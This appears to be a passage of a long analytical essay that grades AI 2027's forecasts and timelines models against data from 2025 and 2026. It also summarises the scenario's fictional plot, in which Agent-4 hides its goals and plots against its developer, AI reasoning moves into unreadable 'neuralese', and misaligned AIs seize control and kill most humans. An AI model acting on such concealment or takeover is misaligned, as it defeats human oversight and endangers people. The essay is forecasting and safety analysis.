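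His clearest miss was on revenue, which he forecast at $100 billion a year and which was estimated at about $60 billion. The estimate calls for some caution because one AI model, Claude, did most of the analysis and another, Gemini, checked it. It also dates from before the forecast's deadline. AI Futures Project estimated that revenue at the leading companies was growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, $60 billion becomes $100 billion in a little over four months, so the 40% shortfall amounts to a small error in timing.

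### Turning time horizons into a date

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model published with *AI 2027* to predict when a company would have a superhuman coder, a target that is easier to connect with current systems. The simpler of the model's two versions extends the growth in METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. The clearest explanation is in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal and who went through the model's code (titotal, 2025).

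The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then guesses what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, because he thought real work was harder than METR's tasks. The model calculates the waiting time from the number of doublings needed and the doubling time, then adds a few months for the system to become fast and cheap.

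The result depends on whether the doubling time stays the same. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 to 45% to superexponential growth, meaning growth that is faster than exponential. In their version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half (about 250 working hours) takes ten doublings. Reaching ten years (about 20,000 working hours) takes a little over sixteen.

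| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's stricter requirement adds 28 months to the wait under steady doubling but only about 8 under superexponential growth, because the superexponential doublings eventually become so short that infinitely many fit into 45 months. So the assumed shape of the curve affects the forecast more than the disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user, according to titotal, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035.

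These figures leave out R&D uplift, which the model applies in both cases and which makes later doublings come sooner. With uplift included, even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

The main complaint in titotal's critique is that too little evidence supports the shape of the curve. METR had only 11 data points. To show how little these constrain the curve, titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches only a few months by then. Six curves based on different but defensible readings of the data gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

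The model also did badly when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was moving about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of this effect was 3 to 30%. Comparing a model with the past is a useful check because the forecaster doesn't have to wait for new data.

The authors' preferred, more complicated version of the model had another problem. This version first predicts when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The write-up described a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used dates the authors had entered by judgement. They replied that adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is reasonable, but agreed they should have explained it better.

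They also admitted that a graph they had shared widely was a rough sketch of the forecast, not output from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%. People had been comparing new AI systems with this curve to see whether *AI 2027* was on track.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the mismatch with the past came largely from a bug. Fixing it pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together with other corrections, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

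The authors still defend superexponential growth, with two arguments. The first is that an AI system that outperforms humans at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than that. The second is that very long tasks require similar skills, such as planning and correcting one's own mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

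titotal's answer to the second argument was to look at what the curve implies. With median values, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI in research. Computing power and staff would hardly change in that time, so it is unclear what would cause such a jump. The first argument is stronger, but it only shows that growth must speed up eventually if AI is to surpass humans at every length of task. It doesn't show that the speed-up has begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%.

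*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. The forecasters make a related point, that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't make the output more reliable. A reader who saw the graphs could easily have thought the date came from the data, when it came mostly from the forecasters' choice of curve.

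### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, and then of superintelligence. The new model still extends METR's time horizons to a guessed threshold, but it ties their growth to effective compute instead of calendar time. In the model, progress slows if companies can't keep expanding their computing power or workforce at the present rate, though help from AI and superexponential growth can speed it up again.

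With Lifland's median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming superexponential growth. The new model predicts one in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference come from a smaller R&D uplift before coding is fully automated. The rest comes in roughly equal parts from slower expected growth in computation and staff, from counting the computation that experiments need, and from updated estimates of other inputs.

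The AI Futures Project says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. One of them corrected an assumption the group hadn't realised it was making, that better algorithms don't get harder to find. Cotra's model had a sound structure and one badly wrong number, but this model also had a structural fault, which new data about time horizons might not have revealed for years.

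Some newspapers misreported the change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that they compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. The old medians were already later than 2027, so part of the reported delay came from comparing two different kinds of estimate.

The new model's forecast still depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo found that switching to steady doubling, with his other values unchanged, delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With steady doubling at the faster recent rate, about every four months, he got 2030. Thomas Kwa reports an even larger effect in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where changing the one parameter that controls this acceleration, out of 33 in the AI Futures model, can move the date from 2028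 to 2049.

Kwa built an alternative model that uses only eight numbers and leaves out time horizons and superexponential growth. In his model, if AI automates a fraction f of research, progress speeds up by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − f). Automating half of the work at most doubles the speed, because people still have to do the other half. Automating 99% could make progress up to 100 times faster. His median date for 99% automation is 2032.

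Kwa concludes that the AI Futures model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His simpler model shows that early dates don't require superexponential growth in time horizons. But it doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures model's results, because he based it on that model and took its inputs from educated guesses, other timelines models and conversations. He spent about 15 hours on it and doesn't put much weight on the exact date it gives. He also doubts that anyone can test it on earlier years, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

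Lifland moved his median from his model's date of late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was the better estimate. But Cotra's errors made her date too late, so forecasters can't assume that unknown mistakes always make a model's date too early.

### Comparing the curve with new measurements

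*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the growth in METR's 80% time horizon during 2025 with the original forecast. For a fair comparison, it used a central path from the runs of the April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 story. The pace multiplier was 1.04, so horizons grew slightly faster than on that path. Against the erroneous graph, the multiplier was 0.66.

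The 1.04 is the right figure for judging the model, and the 0.66 for judging what the group had told the public. Neither is much evidence on whether growth is superexponential. In the example with a 15-minute start, the horizon after a year is about 95 minutes if the doubling time stays constant and 115 minutes if it shrinks. METR's measurements can be off by a factor of two, so they can't distinguish the two curves that early.

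The gap between the two curves grows later, but by then the measurements are less reliable. In the same example, the superexponential curve reaches 16 hours after 21 months, when the steady one is at about six and a half. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are also more expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR might have nearly stopped measuring horizons by 2027, which would make it hard to tell steady growth from a curve rising toward infinity.

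Some researchers think the acceleration is already visible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that progress in horizons at a 50% success rate is well into the superexponential stage. But the post is mainly about software tasks in which the AI can keep testing its work and correcting its mistakes. On many other tasks, the same systems make poor judgements and have trouble noticing them. A very long horizon on these software tasks might therefore be little help in predicting when AI can run a research project.

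The AI Futures Project has begun to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each author weights three ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one of which uses how much AI speeds up coding. They are much less uncertain about the speed-up an automated coder would give than about the time horizon it would need, and the resulting forecast depends less on superexponential growth. Kokotajlo had wanted to extend the trend in this speed-up in December 2025, but he didn't have the data. He hoped for careful studies of coding speed every six months.

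## A graded case: the scenario AI 2027

Besides time horizons, *AI 2027* gives figures for revenue, computing power, company valuations and R&D uplift, and it describes how governments and the public respond. It came out in April 2025, so by October 2026 readers could check its account of 2025 and much of its account of 2026, but not yet the part it is famous for, the takeoff during 2027.

### The story

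The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and aren't widely used. Coding and research agents do better and begin to change those professions. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, to outpace both its American rivals and China. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has raised the R&D uplift to 1.5.

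In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into a group led by one company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and the takeoff begins.

| Date in the story | Stage | R&D uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 |
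| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can't usefully contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI can do all of an AI researcher's work | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Not stated |

In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs enough copies of Agent-3 to match 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Later speedups depend on AI getting better at "research taste", by which AI 2027 means skill at deciding what to study and which experiments to run.

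Agent-4 develops its own goals and hides them. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this, and someone leaks their memo to the press. In October 2027, with DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on and Agent-4 builds successors that serve its goals. By 2030 AI systems control almost everything, and they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer type of AI, and its later systems do what people want. On the podcast AXRP, Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity is luckier in this ending than it should expect to be.

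### What the authors claimed for it

The AI Futures Project presented the scenario as its "best guess", but called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. The authors considered their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest. For 2027, they thought progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, so improvements that take a year in the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

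The dates were also earlier than some of the authors expected. When work on the scenario began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was about 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, but the authors kept the dates because, Lifland told AXRP, shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story.

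One of the scenario's authors commented on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of rival predictions. He said that the scenario had been roughly his "80th percentile" for how aggressive progress would be, meaning that he had seen about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. He also agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions as a description of the median case.

The authors expected reality to be slower than the story, so a pace multiplier somewhat below 1 doesn't refute their view. It is stronger evidence against the impression many readers took from the title.

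### The grading of 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what happened by the end of that year. They wanted to use this kind of comparison as a forecasting method in its own right. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and then lengthens or shortens the remaining timeline to match the observed pace.

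AI Futures Project concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computation, and most of those were on pace. Averaging by category gives those seven less weight, because it counts them as one category.

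As an invented example, suppose the seven predictions about computation have a multiplier of 0.9, and the other eight fall into four categories of two, all with a multiplier of 0.6. The average over predictions is 0.74, while the average over the five categories is 0.66. The authors preferred to average by category because they were most uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computation, and the seven predictions about computation provide little evidence about that. Their reason is good, but the choice makes a large difference to the headline figure.

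| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest training run | Much larger than GPT-4's, and still growing | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

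SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems. The best score was 72% when the prediction was made. By mid-2025 it had risen by 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points, and by the end of the year it had reached only 81%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored about 84%, just short of the predicted 85%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores, so the benchmark is poor evidence either for or against the prediction.

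The prediction for R&D uplift did worst, with a multiplier of only about 0.17. The authors attribute this mainly to having overestimated the initial uplift. Suppose a forecaster believes that uplift is 1.15 in April and predicts 1.3 for December, but later concludes that it was 1.03 in April and 1.17 in December. The real gain of 0.14 is almost as large as the predicted gain of 0.15. But measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.15, uplift has risen by only 0.02, or 13% of the predicted gain.

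So the low multiplier doesn't mean that uplift was growing at a sixth of the predicted speed. One of the authors says in the comments on AI Futures Project's grading that this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh. The mistake still matters to the forecast, because the takeoff can't begin until uplift reaches a certain level, and uplift that starts lower takes longer to get there.

If progress continued at 65% of the pace depicted in AI 2027, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Its authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

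### Newer estimates of the pace

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures a grader combines and how. The group hadn't published a newer grading by early October.

Part of the change arose because the two gradings covered different predictions. In August the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and dropping that result would tend to raise the average. They also dropped the computation predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well. The two gradings therefore don't show how much progress sped up. The largest error in August was in the prediction for a survey measure of how much AI is on the public's mind. The measure had not risen at all, although the authors thought AI was obviously more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether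 they had chosen the wrong survey.

Kokotajlo calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring full automation of coding in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028. Both calculations assume that the scenario reaches this milestone in January 2027. If we instead use the superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March, progress at 75% of the pace would reach it in autumn 2027.

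All these dates depend on progress continuing at the pace measured so far. That is a reasonable assumption for revenue or data centres, but the pace was measured while people did nearly all the research. From 2027 the story's dates depend on AI speeding up the research, and a scenario can be badly wrong about that period even if it is right about the years before.

The scenario's authors have moved their forecasts both earlier and later since publication. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group clarified that its forecasts now assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Delays caused by a government or company deliberately slowing progress therefore won't count against those forecasts, and graders will have to decide how much of any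 delay was deliberate.

### Grading one's own forecast

The authors chose the measures, estimated the values nobody could observe, and decided how to combine them. They don't seem to have used this freedom to raise their own score. They put 65% in the headline when they could have defended 75% or 84%, and they identified their own worst results.

They graded the story's descriptive passages more loosely. They marked a long account of how companies train chatbots as correct, while admitting that it was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it. They had also predicted that chatbots would have no more public outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and they flagged the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced extremist posts, as a possible counterexample. They weren't sure it counted, because users had partly provoked it.

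Readers found other problems. One asked how the authors could approve of sentences about Agent-1 when the erroneous time-horizon graph they had shared implied that Agent-1 could do tasks lasting a week or more, far beyond any system of 2025. Another pointed out that companies now seemed to release their best coding agents about a month after building them, while he had inferred a gap of at least four months from the story. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. This matters beyond the score for 2025 because the secrecy around Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 depends on OpenBrain keeping its best models to itself.

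A third reader objected to the grade for biological weapons. In the story, Agent-1 could substantially help terrorists design them, and the authors graded this as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. But Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for the higher level, so its decision was a precaution and did not establish that the danger exists. The studies behind these decisions mostly tested whether AI helps beginners, and gave little evidence about practical laboratory work. "Unclear" would have been a fairer grade.

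No outsider appears to have graded every prediction in the scenario. Outside assessments mostly dispute its assumptions or motives. For example, *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reads the story as a version of OpenAI's business plan, because the government in it considers seizing rival companies' data centres and giving them to the leading company. That might be a reason to be suspicious of the authors' choices, but it isn't evidence about whether revenue reached $18 billion.

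### The chapters for 2026

The main developments in the scenario's 2026 are that AI automates much of the coding at OpenBrain, China responds, and AI starts to take jobs. The scenario also gives figures for the end of the year, which hasn't arrived. The table shows where things stood in early October.

| Prediction for 2026 | Position in early October |
|---|---|
| AI does much of the coding in AI research | Largely right |
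| China merges its AI research | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months |
| AI takes some jobs and disrupts hiring of junior programmers | Partly right |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion | Apparently reached early |
| Leading company worth $2.5 trillion | Well short |
| R&D uplift reaches 1.9 | Uncertain, probably lower |

AI Futures Project considers the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". It is less satisfied with the scenario's claim that OpenBrain was by then secure against the best criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. It thinks Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against their own AI agents, a threat that the security scale it used didn't clearly cover. Alexander partly foresaw this in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he predicted that AI hacking would frighten people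 before AI-related biological weapons did.

The clearest failure is the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese leadership commits fully to AI, starts sharing research between companies, and sends over 80% of new chips to a single site next to a nuclear power station. The authors say they aren't experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened. In March 2026, traders in a small Manifold prediction market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave the chapter's prediction a 9% chance of coming true by the end of the year. The authors did better on the starting conditions, since they still consider their estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI computing power reasonable.

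This failure affects later steps in the forecast. In the story, China needs its central project to make use of the stolen Agent-2, and OpenBrain's officials are reluctant to stop using Agent-4 because DeepCent is two months behind. Without a central project, China would probably put less pressure on those officials. But the leading American companies are within about two months of one another, much closer than in the story, and competition among them could create the same pressure. A committee in 2027 might then face a similar choice, but with an option that doesn't exist with China, because the American government can regulate all the American companies at once.

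**Jobs.** In the scenario's late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", the stock market has risen 30% in a year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. This fits the scenario's modest claim about jobs quite well, though the finding covers more occupations than programming and its cause is hard to isolate. In the scenario, AI can also do everything taught in a computer science degree, which Manifold traders gave a 48% chance.

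**Revenue.** In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion over the whole of 2026, and by December it is earning at a rate of $55 billion a year. These figures are consistent. A company whose annualized revenue grew by a constant percentage each month, from $18 billion to $55 billion, would take in about $33 billion over the year.

Real companies seem to have passed the higher figure months early. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's run rate had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, put OpenAI close to $70 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the OpenAI figure needs particular caution because other reports had put it at just over $40 billion only six weeks earlier. Even so, revenue is the story's best numerical prediction, and it was too low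 rather than too high.

**Valuation.** OpenAI's valuation is a smaller multiple of its revenue than OpenBrain's is in the story. In late September OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That is 20 times its revenue using Axios's figure, or 35 times using the older one. OpenBrain is worth about 45 times its annualised revenue at the end of 2026. Investors may not expect what comes next in the story, and they may also expect competition to hold profits down.

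### Does AI-assisted research accelerate?

The rest of the scenario depends on one feedback loop, in which AI that automates coding speeds up research enough to produce better AI researchers, which speed it up further. If this feedback is weak, accurate predictions about agents and revenue don't imply superintelligence in 2027.

Measurements of the first part of this process vary widely. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. A later METR study found them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. AI Futures Project cites higher figures from internal surveys of Anthropic's staff, with a median of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and an average of 4 in April 2026 for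 the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

The figures of 1.25 and 4 are hard to compare, because the first survey covered only 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the two figures are different kinds of average. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The authors recognise this and argue that growth would still be rapid if the bias were constant. That is correct, but the bias may have grown if staff have become more enthusiastic.

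Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI currently speeds up coding by a factor of 2. He expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks an AI able to replace a company's programmers would speed up coding by a factor of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. He treats METR's estimate of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Starting there, the same calculation takes 44 months and gives spring 2030, so the uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today changes the forecast by almost two years.

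The effect on research as a whole depends on how much of the work is coding. If, for example, coding takes up 40% of the time spent on a research project and nothing else gets faster, doubling the speed of coding makes research 1.25 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes research 1.43 times as fast. Even instant coding gives only 1.67, which is less than the 1.9 that the story reaches by the end of 2026. Researchers would probably shift toward work that relies more on coding, so the real limit would be higher. But the survey figure of 4 doesn't mean that Anthropic has already passed the story's 1.9.

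Anthropic published a broader measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Under the formula in Kwa's simpler timelines model, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast if AI fully automated 26% of the work and gave no help with the rest. An uplift of 1.9 would require automating about 47%. But AI does help with the rest, and the work Claude leads isn't fully automated, so the formula can't determine the actual uplift.

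Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In the scenario, the overall pace doesn't double until January 2027, when uplift reaches 3. Uplift applies only to the half of progress that comes from algorithms, so the scenario's uplift of 1.5 to 1.9 during 2026 makes overall progress just 25 to 45% faster. Anthropic's finding therefore rules out a takeoff well ahead of the scenario's schedule, but it is consistent with both that schedule and a world where the feedback stays weak.

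*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) considers the feedback itself and judges it "not currently strong enough". This is more relevant to the scenario than any count of tasks, because AI could do a large and growing share of research without setting off a takeoff. A takeoff depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, as the discussion of Good's argument showed. But the paper's judgement is only about the present. The scenario's writers wouldn't expect strong feedback in September 2026 either, and they could accept this judgement while still predicting a takeoff.

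Lifland told AXRP that a fast takeoff, if it happens, will probably come from AI getting better at research taste, which hardly anyone had studied publicly. In the scenario, Agent-2's research taste in January 2027 is only as good as that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 already matches "expert humans". If these hold up, AI research taste is ahead of the scenario. But the test used tasks whose answers can be checked, while the hardest research decisions are those whose value nobody can check for months.

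Until August 2026, the authors' model ignored the time it takes to train a new AI system with improved algorithms. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. In September 2027 of the story, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. If applying a better algorithm requires a training run of several weeks, OpenBrain can't use many of those discoveries right away. The story partly avoids this problem because OpenBrain updates its models every day instead of training each one from scratch, but the takeoff then depends on daily updates being able to incorporate a year of new ideas each week.

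### AI as normal technology

The best-known rival account, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, came out in the same month as the scenario. It treats AI as an important technology comparable to electricity and the internet. It argues that inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, and that the last two are slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, an AI company could improve its algorithms very quickly while the rest of the world changed only as fast as its institutions could adapt.

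In July 2025 the AI Futures Project published Alexander's answer, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One of the main replies is already part of the scenario, in which the takeoff requires only OpenBrain to adopt AI. The company can automate its own research whether or not hospitals and law firms use AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the story's economic and military effects, but not the development of superintelligence.

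This reply works only if a company can learn what it needs without relying on the outside world. An AI system gets immediate feedback on coding and mathematics, but skills such as running a business or persuading a government may need slow experience with real people. Experiments on large models also need chips and power that other companies supply. So Narayanan and Kapoor's account could still apply inside OpenBrain, and how far it does depends on how strong the research feedback is.

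The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either account. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption. Lifland has argued that revenue deserves far more weight than anecdotes about companies struggling to use AI. But revenue might be even higher if today's systems could do in ordinary workplaces everything that their benchmark scores suggest. Both accounts can also explain rapid progress in coding.

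In November 2025 the two groups jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until something like human-level general AI exists, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. Correct predictions about 2025 and 2026 are therefore weaker support for the scenario than they look, because someone who expected ordinary technological change could have made many of them too.

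A more specific disagreement is about software. In the story, developers make polished video games in a month by July 2027. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* rejects this and predicts that AI won't substantially speed up software projects or outperform most programmers by the end of that year. Graders can check these claims well before anyone knows whether AI is improving itself. But one of the scenario's authors accepted most of the sceptic's predictions as his median expectation, so he wouldn't be much surprised if the sceptic is right and the story fails.

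### Links that remain untested

The theft of Agent-2, the arrival of the superhuman coder, and all later events in the scenario are still in the future. The authors expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

Some of the remaining links will be easy to grade. In the story, AI systems stop reasoning in written English by about April 2027 and instead pass themselves long lists of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". It says that if the systems that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, researchers will find it much easier to notice bad behaviour, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A grader who finds that neuralese hasn't arrived should therefore mark that prediction as wrong and also treat Agent-4's ability to hide its goals as less likely.

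The claims about the models' goals are harder to grade. In the story, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended. Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't plot against anyone, and Agent-4 plots against the company, OpenBrain. One reader of AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that alignment can't be measured the way a benchmark score can, so these claims stay ungraded until something goes wrong. Even then the evidence could be ambiguous. In the story, OpenBrain's tests lead to alarms about Agent-4 that may be false.

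The endings depend on all of this and also on how officials would act with weeks to decide and no precedent. AI 2027 drew on tabletop exercises for ideas about this, but people playing a president don't face a president's risks. From October 2027, the story also requires guesses about the strategy of AI systems more capable than its writers, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

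## Comparison with surveys, forecasting panels and expert opinion

Kokotajlo's claim that sensible moderates keep getting AI wrong can be partly tested, because surveys and panels have forecast some of the same things as the scenario writers. The experts and champion forecasters of 2022 badly underestimated AI, which supports his claim. The evidence supports it less for people who follow AI closely, whose forecasts for 2025 were about as good as those in *AI 2027*.

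### The AI Digest survey

From December 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom had found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. They weren't typical even of people working in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. So the survey mostly shows what people with an outlook like that of *AI 2027* expected a few months before that scenario was published.

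| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
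| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld. Some who explained their low Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, but combining the two groups gave a figure that was almost exactly right. The 40.7% is itself uncertain, because Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

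The survey's largest error was on revenue. Many respondents expected the three companies' combined revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that does not fully explain the error. The companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI's analyst found the error striking because the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else.

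Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where many hadn't expected models to give beginners meaningful help. OpenAI raised all three ratings. But these questions were about OpenAI's decisions, and it can raise a rating as a precaution.

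Unlike most stories, the survey also allows a check of calibration. About a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the answer, but across all seven questions about 77% did, very close to the 80% expected. Seven outcomes from a single year are too few to show that the respondents are well calibrated in general.

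### Early and late timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that the scores measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree largely about how much benchmarks mean.

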